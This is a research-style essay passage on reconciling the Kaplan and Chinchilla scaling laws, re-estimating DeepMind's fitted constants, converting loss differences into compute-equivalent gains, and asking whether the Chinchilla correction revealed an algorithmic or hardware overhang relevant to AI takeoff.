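Learning rate decay, which DeepMind had suspected, had little effect. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The tuned runs used no decay and still gave an exponent of about 0.5, and the fit to the RefinedWeb runs put the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Decay lowers the loss, and the benefit grows with compute, but it barely changes the best split between model size and training data. The two text collections gave similar exponents at every stage, so differences in training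 data probably explain little either.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same answer with algebra. OpenAI excluded embedding parameters, which convert tokens to numbers. Their count grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width if its proportions stay the same. From DeepMind's list of models, Pearce and Song estimated:

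total parameters ≈ n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

where n is the number of parameters without embeddings. At n = 1 million, the embeddings add 4.7 million, more than four-fifths of the total. At n = 1 billion, they add 47 million, or about 5%.

Counting only n can make the fitted exponent too high. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as many tokens. If the total parameter count rises from 5.75 million to 57.5 million, n rises from 1 million to about 41 million. A researcher who counts only n therefore records a model 41 times larger and 410 times as much compute, which gives an exponent of 0.62. Comparing models at equal recorded compute steepens the slope further, because the uncounted compute makes the smallest models appear to use less compute than they do.

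Pearce and Song simulated OpenAI's study using DeepMind's loss formula, with models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models of at most 4.6 million parameters, obtaining an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using several learning-rate schedules per model instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind had expected it to fall.

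The same omission helps explain another disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as compute to the power −0.057, while DeepMind's formula implies a much steeper exponent of −0.155 for the part of the loss above E. OpenAI's curve had no E, so it had to describe the whole loss with one straight line on logarithmic axes. Pearce and Song's simulation of OpenAI's conditions gave exponents of −0.066 to −0.069.

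The two papers differ on how much of the gap the parameter count explains by itself. Pearce and Song could attribute nearly all of it to the parameter count because they started from OpenAI's adjusted exponent, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted one and found that warmup and tuning mattered too. Porian and colleagues' account is more convincing because their experiments were far larger. However, they tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, though they checked their tuning results and judged the effect small.

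All of these errors shrink as models grow. OpenAI measured a slope on small models, where the errors were large, and mistakenly extended it to larger models, where they had almost vanished. Finding the mistake did not take much compute. Porian and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a typical experiment and 2 × 10²⁰ on tuning, together about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI could have done this in 2020 if anyone had known which details to check.

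### Epoch AI's replication

DeepMind's fitted formula also had errors. Its five constants predict the loss for any N and D, so other researchers have used them in theories and forecasts well beyond the original question. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the constants for Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper in which each dot is a training run. They converted the plot to a format that stores each dot's position and colour as numbers. The horizontal position gives the training compute, the vertical position gives the model size, and the colour gives the loss. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs. They set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and strangely high losses, and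 repeated DeepMind's fitting procedure on the other 240.

| | Published fit, as printed | Published fit, before rounding | Re-estimated fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Exponent for N | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
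| Best N at Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best D at Gopher's budget | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

The last four rows are calculated from the constants using the formulas for the best split. The re-estimated fit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the split DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

One fault was that the Chinchilla paper rounded its constants. Comments in its source file give the unrounded values, including 0.2849 for β, which the paper reports as 0.28. This small change matters because β is the exponent on D, a very large number. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term from 0.30 to 0.34, an error of 13%. Restoring the missing digits closes most of the gap between DeepMind's fit and the best one, measured by how probable each makes the recovered losses.

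The other fault was in the fitting. An optimiser adjusts the constants to reduce the total error and stops when further steps seem to improve the fit too little. DeepMind's code averaged the error across runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best constants.

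The early stop also explains why DeepMind's error bars were so narrow. DeepMind estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, and each time the optimiser stopped close to where it began, so its estimates barely varied. DeepMind put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, an interval that excludes the 0.456 implied by its own unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues, using 240 runs, found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times as wide. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching DeepMind's precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, a total of 600,000. DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

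Within the range of the data, the two fits are more alike than their constants suggest. For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the unrounded published fit gives a loss of 2.20 and the re-estimated fit gives 2.22. However, E accounts for 1.69 of the loss in the published fit and the shortage of data for 0.30, compared with 1.82 and 0.20 in the re-estimated fit. The choice of fit therefore matters little for predicting loss near DeepMind's experiments, but it matters a good deal for estimating how much more text could help.

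The re-estimated constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues report that restoring the five discarded runs leaves the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. But the constants they print for that fit (A = 463.3, B = 12,530, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452) give 123 billion parameters and about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. These constants also imply an exponent of 0.57 for model size, not the 0.512 printed beside them. Leaving the five runs out is reasonable, since nobody knows why their losses were so high, but a result that depends on five runs out of 245 is less certain than its standard errors suggest.

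The choice between these sizes has little effect on the loss. Under the re-estimated fit, the best model at Gopher's budget has 72 billion parameters, and building one with 123 billion instead raises the loss by about 0.003, which is equivalent to wasting about 10% of the compute. But the best ratio becomes more uncertain as the law is extrapolated to larger budgets. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

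### How much error the ratio survives

Even the sizes of DeepMind's models are somewhat uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from the dimensions listed in the Chinchilla paper. A standard formula gave a different count from DeepMind's for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A modified formula, which counts more parameters for one type of layer, matched 44 of the 50.

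Schaeffer and colleagues ran Epoch AI's fitting code with all three sets of counts. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. It fell slightly, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, which is well within the uncertainty.

They then deliberately corrupted the parameter counts. Multiplying them all by the same factor raised or lowered the ratio but left it nearly constant across compute budgets. Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed the results more, because 40 million parameters can double the size of a small model but barely change a large one. Across the range they tried, α varied from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes had a similar effect.

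This fits the explanation of OpenAI's error. Leaving out the embeddings removes a far larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's, which lowers the fitted α and makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute. The 20-to-1 ratio can therefore hold if every model's parameters are miscounted by the same 15%, but not if the error depends strongly on model size. Schaeffer and colleagues trained no new models, so their tests cannot reveal problems in DeepMind's losses or in the data Epoch AI recovered.

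DeepMind's fixed-compute method fits a parabola to each loss curve, which can miss the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with no noise in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. The method finds the right answer when α and β are equal, because the curve is then symmetric. When they differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, and the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place. With DeepMind's published exponents, the predicted number of tokens was off by 0.3% when the models ranged from half to twice the best size, and by 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times that size.

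A narrow range creates a different problem, because researchers choose which sizes to train before they know where the minimum is. If they guess badly, few of their models lie near it. An error of the same factor at every budget shifts the predicted sizes but not the exponent. If the error grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and predictions get worse the further the law is extrapolated. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both problems in the published plots for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model.

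To estimate how much compute the parabolas would waste, they recovered the Llama 3 data from Meta's plots and compared the parabolas with a direct fit of the loss formula. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than the direct fit. Following them would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth roughly $1.4 million. On DeepMind's data, the estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget was 37.9%. It fell to 12.5% after they removed badly centred runs and valleys that were too flat for a minimum to be located.

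These percentages assume that the direct fit is correct, which is doubtful for the Chinchilla data. To check their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. Their constants imply a best size of about 124 billion parameters at Gopher's budget, almost the same size as Epoch AI's fit gives with the five odd runs restored. Some of the apparent waste may therefore come from error in the direct fit rather than in the parabolas.

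They also found a simpler way to fit the formula. Once α and β are fixed, the loss is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values exactly. That leaves only two numbers to search over instead of five. In the usual five-number search, large changes in A and B may barely alter the quality of the fit, so an optimiser can easily stop too soon, as DeepMind's did.

### Rival fits to the same data

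Better optimisation does not remove all the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for different sets of constants that fit the same training runs equally well. They used four collections of runs, including 123 runs from DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments. For each collection, they fitted the loss formula in the usual way, then searched for other constants that gave the same or a smaller error. From these they took the highest and lowest predictions of loss at 300 times the largest training budget, with 20 tokens per parameter.

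The rival fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure left errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example with ten data points, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in the compute required. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed that example to be ambiguous, so it shows that well-optimised fits can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

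Extrapolating by a factor of 300 is not unusual in this subject, since DeepMind's fixed-compute method extrapolated almost as far to reach Gopher's budget. Chinchilla's results supported the predicted split of compute between model size and training data, but they did not test the whole loss curve. Someone can be fairly confident that Gopher was too large for its training data and still be unsure how much extra compute it would have needed to match Chinchilla.

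### Signs of an overstretched law

Several warning signs can help a reader decide how far to trust a scaling law:

- The forecast lies hundreds of times beyond the largest run, and nobody has trained a model in between. Even a modest test can help: Porian and colleagues trained one model with about three times the compute of their other runs, and its loss fell on the curve they had predicted.
- The runs cover too few ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run has D = 20N, both terms of the formula become powers of N, and the data can barely tell them apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that DeepMind's formula, fitted to runs with a fixed ratio, explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios. OpenAI's 2020 formula explained 50%.
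- Another formula predicts new runs better. *Skaling* (2026) tests one that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. On one large collection of runs, it had about a third of the error of DeepMind's formula for larger models and less than half for longer training, but only a slight advantage at the greatest distance.
- Removing a few runs, or measuring the error differently, changes the recommended model size by more than the stated uncertainty.
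- A fixed cost, such as the vocabulary or the warmup, takes up a large share of the smallest runs.

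## Measuring how much compute the correction saved

A drop in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Compute is a more useful unit because laboratories pay for it and forecasters extrapolate it. Researchers measure the improvement from a better training method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new method's loss. If the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, the gain is 2.

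*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute. With a gain of f(C), the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. Any single figure, such as "Chinchilla saved a factor of three", is the value of this function at one compute budget.

### Converting loss into compute

For Gopher, the published fit gives:

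L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

More parameters and text can reduce only the 0.303 above E. The task is to find the cheapest N and D that reach the same loss. The condition for the best split at a fixed budget, α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, applies here too, because a split that gives the lowest loss for its compute is also the cheapest way to reach that loss. The size term should therefore supply β/(α + β) of the 0.303, or 45%, and the data term the other 55%:

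406.4/N^0.34 = 0.137, so N ≈ 16 billion

410.7/D^0.28 = 0.166, so D ≈ 1.3 trillion

By the 6ND rule, this smaller model needs 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher needed 5.04 × 10²³, so the gain is 3.9.

The middle steps reduce to a formula for the least compute that can reach a given loss:

C = K/(L − E)^(1/α + 1/β)

For the published fit, Gundlach and colleagues give K = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ and an exponent of 6.5. For the re-estimated fit, K is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and the exponent is 5.6. With exponents this large, reducing the loss above E by 1% takes about 6% more compute, so an error in the constants that hardly affects the predicted loss can change the gain substantially.

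The table repeats the calculation for GPT-3 and for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of 1.44 tokens per parameter for PaLM, which works out to 780 billion tokens.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 540 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 780 billion |
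| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 5.04 × 10²³ | 2.53 × 10²⁴ |
| Cheapest equal model, published fit | 15 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 16 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens |
| **Gain, published fit** | **3.0** | **3.9** | **3.6** |
| Gain, published fit before rounding | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Cheapest equal model, re-estimated fit | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 47 billion parameters, 0.89 trillion tokens | 116 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens |
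| **Gain, re-estimated fit** | **1.6** | **2.0** | **1.7** |

The choice of constants changes the gain by about a factor of two. Rounding in the Chinchilla paper accounts for roughly a third of the difference, and the rest comes from the optimiser that stopped too early. The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Gopher, 1.99 and 2.00, but 0.25 of that loss comes from a shortage of text in the published fit and only 0.13 in the re-estimated fit. Under the re-estimated fit, training on more text would therefore have saved less compute. That fit describes the recovered training runs better, so a gain of 1.6 to 2 is the better estimate for these models.

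DeepMind's two large models differ in too many ways for their measured losses to show how much compute the correction saved. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.08. The published fit predicts a difference of 0.06 on the training text, and the re-estimated fit predicts 0.03. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and may have seen more of the test passages during training, and either could explain why the measured difference is larger than predicted.

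The estimated saving also depends on where the comparison starts. The table starts from an old model and shows how a model could match it with less compute. We could instead start from Chinchilla and ask how large a model trained on 300 billion tokens would have to be to match it. Under the re-estimated fit, it would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly eight times Gopher's compute. Under the published fit, no size would be enough, because the shortage of text alone adds 0.251 to the loss, while Chinchilla's total loss above E is 0.247. But developers probably would not have kept to 300 billion tokens indefinitely, since Google had already gone well beyond that for PaLM.

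### The $9 million claim about PaLM

The best-known estimate of the saving is from Nardo (2022), who wrote in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that Google Brain spent about $12 million training PaLM and wasted $9 million of it. Nardo compared PaLM with a 45-billion-parameter model trained on 1.75 trillion tokens. Under the published fit, both reach a loss of 1.94, but the smaller model needs a quarter of the compute.

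The calculation assumes that PaLM trained on 585 billion tokens, but the true figure is 780 billion. Nardo's source may have listed words instead of tokens, since 585 is exactly three-quarters of 780 and a token of English averages about three-quarters of a word. Correcting the token count makes little difference to the result. With the published fit, the waste is then 72%, or $8.7 million out of $12 million. Changing the fit's constants matters much more, and with the re-estimated ones the waste falls to 42%, or about $5 million.

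The $12 million is uncertain. Nardo cites an outside estimate of $9 million to $23 million, and 42% of that range is roughly $4 million to $10 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the true cost of a training run could be several times higher or lower than such estimates. The calculation also leaves out the cost of text, although Google would have needed at least 2 trillion tokens to make the saving.

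Nardo later blamed the waste on DeepMind not sharing its results with Google Brain, although both belonged to Alphabet. But Ho and colleagues think Google probably trained PaLM before the new scaling law existed. If so, DeepMind may have had little to share when the run began.

### Why the gain grows with compute

A misjudged split costs more at larger budgets because the error in model size keeps growing. Suppose a model is k times too large for its budget, and so has k times too little text. At the best split, the size and data terms supply fixed shares of the loss above E, s = β/(α + β) and t = α/(α + β). Making the model k times larger divides the size term by k^α, and cutting the text by the same factor multiplies the data term by k^β. Converting the result into compute gives:

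gain = (s × k^(−α) + t × k^β)^(1/α + 1/β)

With the re-estimated constants, the gain from correcting the split is only 1.2 when the model is twice the best size for its budget. The gain rises to 1.9 at four times the best size, 4.2 at eight times and 11 at sixteen times. The re-estimated fit puts Gopher at about four times the best size. The published fit puts Gopher at about nine times, so it gives a much larger gain.

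The two exponents determine how fast k grows. Under the Kaplan rule, it grows as C^(0.73 − 0.50), or C^0.23. Once k is large, the data term dominates and the gain rises as k^(1 + β/α), which is roughly k². The gain then grows as about C^0.46 and nearly triples with each tenfold increase. (Using the published constants, Gundlach and colleagues get an exponent of 0.508, which is slightly more than a tripling.)

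They took the published fit as true and used it to estimate how much compute would be wasted by following the Kaplan rule exactly. The two recommend the same split of compute between parameters and data at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan split needs 3.7 times as much compute as the published fit's split to reach the same loss. At GPT-3's budget, the factor is about 11, because the Kaplan rule as they read it calls for about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's reading of the rule gives a smaller model at every budget. At GPT-3's, it gives about 310 billion parameters, and the factor is nearly 6. OpenAI departed from its own rule when it trained GPT-3, which reduced the factor to 3.0 under the same constants.

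### What laboratories had actually been doing

Nardo checked whether the rest of the field had done the same. A database of machine learning systems listed 73 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022, and gave both the parameter count and the amount of training data for 45 of them. Nardo fitted trend lines to those 45 and compared them with two hypothetical histories in which developers used the same compute but all followed one of the rules exactly.

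| | Growth in parameters per year | Growth in tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 4.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Actual trend | 3.0 times | 2.3 times |
| Published fit | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |

The field had followed neither rule. Model size grew as about C^0.57, closer to the Chinchilla exponent than to Kaplan's 0.73. However, the sample mixes small research models with the largest ones, and several of the largest were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

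Nardo found this surprising, because the Kaplan rule was widely accepted. Ho and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and described the token ratios of GPT-3 and PaLM as close to what Kaplan's scaling laws recommend. Both statements can be right, because the Kaplan paper supports two different recommendations. The 0.73 exponent is its advice on dividing a growing budget. The paper also has a formula for loss in terms of N and D, which Nardo writes as:

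L = (1.54 × 10¹⁰/N^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³/D)^0.103

If this formula is minimised at a fixed budget, the best model size grows as C^(1/1.738), or C^0.575, which is almost exactly the slope in Nardo's data. At GPT-3's budget, the best combination is 170 billion parameters and 308 billion tokens, and OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. At PaLM's budget, the best combination is 565 billion parameters and 746 billion tokens, and Google used 540 billion and 780 billion. The match suggests that these developers used the loss formula, or a similar rule, rather than the 0.73 exponent.

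In practice, the correction was therefore closer to lowering the exponent from 0.57 to 0.50 than from 0.73 to 0.50. With that gap, the error in model size grows by a factor of only about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. This fits the re-estimated gains, which rise only from 1.6 for GPT-3 to 1.7 for PaLM, even though PaLM used eight times as much compute.

### The correction's share of algorithmic progress

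We can judge the size of a gain of 2 by comparing it with the gains from all the other ways researchers improved their use of compute in those years. Ho and colleagues fitted a modified scaling law to about 230 language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. Extrapolating that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000. In an appendix, they estimated that replacing Kaplan's scaling law with DeepMind's gave a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and 4 at the scale of PaLM.

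Because gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be compared in logarithms, which makes a fourfold gain 14% of a 22,000-fold total and a 1.75-fold gain 6%. If compute requirements halve every eight months, a fourfold gain equals 16 months of average progress, and the re-estimated gains of 1.6 to 2 times equal five to eight months. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, laboratories would have needed only four to six months of growth to match the re-estimated gains without the correction.

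Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the total of 22,000 by adding up individual innovations. They trained small models, removed improvements such as newer activation functions, and measured how much compute each had saved. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The advantage of Transformers grew with scale, so the team extrapolated it to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

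| Change | Gain | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers split by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The correction comes second, far behind the Transformer but ahead of all the smaller changes combined. Its share depends on several assumptions. The published constants give a 3.7-fold gain, while the re-estimated ones give a 2.3-fold gain and reduce the correction's share to about 10%. The total stays the same because Gundlach and colleagues measured Transformers with a good split and calculated the results for Kaplan-style ones from those measurements, so a smaller correction leaves more of the total to the Transformer. They also assume that developers had followed the Kaplan rule, but acknowledge that for many models nobody knows whether they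 did. Gains of 1.6- to 2-fold, as in GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, would be 6% to 9% of the total.

The total is less certain than these shares suggest, because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the comparison extends over several orders of magnitude. When they changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.7× gain would be 21% of the smaller total and 12% of the larger.

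Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used this work to argue that ordinary algorithmic progress has been slow. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts the combined gain from changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at probably less than a factor of 10. Mixture-of-experts contributes the most, a factor of 2 or 3. On this accounting, a correction worth a factor of 2 to 4 would be between a quarter and two-fifths of all such progress since the Transformer. This share is much larger than in the other estimates because the total excludes the Transformer. Byrnes also leaves out better training data, longer context windows and hardware-specific optimisation, and stresses having no experience of training language models.

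Byrnes describes the old split as the one exception to the rule that developers keep their training settings close to the best available. He suggests it lasted until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The first explanation fits the fact that the gain grows with compute. The second is weaker, since Porian and colleagues later traced the error with about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, although they knew where to look.

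Byrnes also disputes the eight-month halving time. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, so if developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only increased compute, a measure that uses LSTMs as its baseline would show algorithms improving every year without any new invention. The Chinchilla correction has the same effect when the baseline is a model whose compute is split between parameters and data by the Kaplan rule. A commenter on the essay replied that Ho and colleagues' data include models trained with different amounts of compute at different dates, which could in principle separate the effects of better algorithms and greater scale. The commenter conceded that compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues had themselves given scale dependence as a reason for caution about the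 figure of 22,000, and if the true total is smaller, the Chinchilla correction accounts for a larger share of it.

### The HellaSwag objection

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay cited results that seem to show the correction saved little compute. The comment compared three families of models on the HellaSwag continuation test. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are open families from 2023, and Cerebras-GPT followed the Chinchilla split. DeepMind's Gopher models date from 2021 and, according to the commenter, followed Kaplan's approach, yet they matched the scores of the two later families with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no published algorithm that explained the difference and took this as evidence that much algorithmic progress goes unmeasured.

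Byrnes replied that better training data could explain it just as well. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia trained on the Pile, which has about 100 gigabytes of books. DeepMind's MassiveText has about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly twenty times as much, and 2.7 terabytes of news. Byrnes said DeepMind might also have had better-tuned settings or unpublished methods, but he thought the comparison slightly favoured data as the explanation, since Gopher was the older model.

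Other evidence makes the data explanation plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets required amounts of compute within a factor of 3 of one another to reach a given performance, while a newer dataset reportedly reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10. A difference in data can therefore matter more than the whole gain from a better split of compute between model size and training data.

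HellaSwag is also a poor test of how compute is split between model size and training data. Chinchilla beat Gopher by only 1.6 points on it, compared with 7.6 on MMLU, and the 1.6 points include the effect of a better optimiser. Gopher's tenfold advantage over models from other laboratories is consistent with either a twofold or a fourfold gain from the correction, because the models differed in data and training settings as well as in the split.

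## Deciding whether the correction exposed an overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources or ideas that could raise AI capability quickly once somebody uses it. It matters to the takeoff dispute because it would let capability jump without a matching jump in spending or chip production. Chinchilla looks like a small example, since DeepMind already had the computers and the text and mainly changed how it used them. But writers on takeoff use "overhang" to mean several things, and the Chinchilla result has different implications for each.

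### Spare hardware, unspent money and unused methods

The oldest version of the overhang idea concerns hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software. The first such system could then become many almost at once.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their reasoning. If software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will run on the biggest machine its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left for copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is hard to develop and arrives late, hardware will have improved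 in the meantime, and the developers can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg therefore expected an early arrival to be fairly smooth and a late one to be sharp.

Andy Jones applied the word "overhang" to money. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour, at a time when Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $40 billion a year on research and capital equipment. A billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger seemed affordable, and Jones expected such projects within months. Nine months later, Jones wrote that progress had fallen well short of this. The companies still had the money, but persuading them to spend it had been much harder than Jones expected. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, used only eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The writer Gwern Branwen thought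 GPT-3 had itself used up a small overhang of this kind, the budgets of ordinary industrial research groups, and that going much further would need larger budgets.

Chinchilla's gain came from an algorithmic overhang, which is performance that existing compute and data could already yield with a better training method that nobody yet uses. The gain did not depend on idle chips or a much larger budget. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers an extreme case, in which AI systems find better methods so quickly that capability climbs steeply on existing hardware.

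*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* combines all three kinds. It measures capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and gives each a fixed room to grow. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a set level, so software gains made before then leave less room for software gains afterwards. Software gains matter most in the model because software has the most room to grow and developers can improve it fastest. On this view, Chinchilla made a later takeoff slightly slower. However, the essay sets several of its numbers arbitrarily and assumes that the room to grow is fixed.

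The correction also enlarged the hardware overhang. Running a model on a token takes a third as much compute as training it on one, so the compute that trained a model can then run it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This is 0.9 trillion tokens for Gopher and 4.2 trillion for Chinchilla. If training compute rises a hundredfold, the number of tokens grows 3.5 times under the Kaplan rule and about tenfold under the Chinchilla split. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern had called the gap between the compute needed to create a network and the compute needed to run it the "neural net overhang". Gwern argued that this gap makes a sudden expansion the default, because a developer who finishes training can run thousands of copies on the same machines.

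### Four tests of the overhang

To judge whether an algorithmic overhang could make capability jump, it helps to ask whether the gain needs more compute, how large it is, how quickly a developer can achieve it, and whether one developer can achieve it alone.

Chinchilla used only slightly more compute than Gopher and was trained on the same text collection, MassiveText. The token counts below come from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Gopher, and the other columns from Hoffmann and colleagues.

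| Part of MassiveText | Tokens available | Share of Chinchilla's training text | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 45% | 1.24 |
| Books | 560 billion | 30% | 0.75 |
| C4 (web pages) | 182 billion | 10% | 0.77 |
| News | 676 billion | 10% | 0.21 |
| GitHub code | 422 billion | 4% | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 1% | 3.40 |

MassiveText held 2.35 trillion tokens, and Gopher used less than 13% of them. About 1.27 trillion of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were new to the model, and the rest were repeats. Rae and colleagues date MassiveText to November 2020, so DeepMind had enough text for Chinchilla about sixteen months before it announced the model. It did not have enough for a much longer training run with the same mixture, because Chinchilla had already used all of MassiveWeb, the largest ingredient.

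Chinchilla's better optimiser, AdamW, was public by 2019, so Gopher's developers could have made this improvement too with the compute they had.

The gain was equivalent to about a twofold increase in compute under the re-estimated fit, compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold increase that Jones thought companies could already afford. It looks larger against forecasts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 73 forecasters who predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla was equivalent to about 14 months of progress at the forecast pace of 6.3 points a year. But Gopher had already beaten the June 2022 prediction by December 2021, which suggests that the forecasters underestimated the pace and that the step was equivalent to less than 14 months of actual progress.

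How quickly developers took the gain can be read from the dates of their models.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| 4 April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 |
| February 2023 | LLaMA 65B | Meta | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
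| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | Google | fewer than PaLM | more than PaLM | not disclosed |

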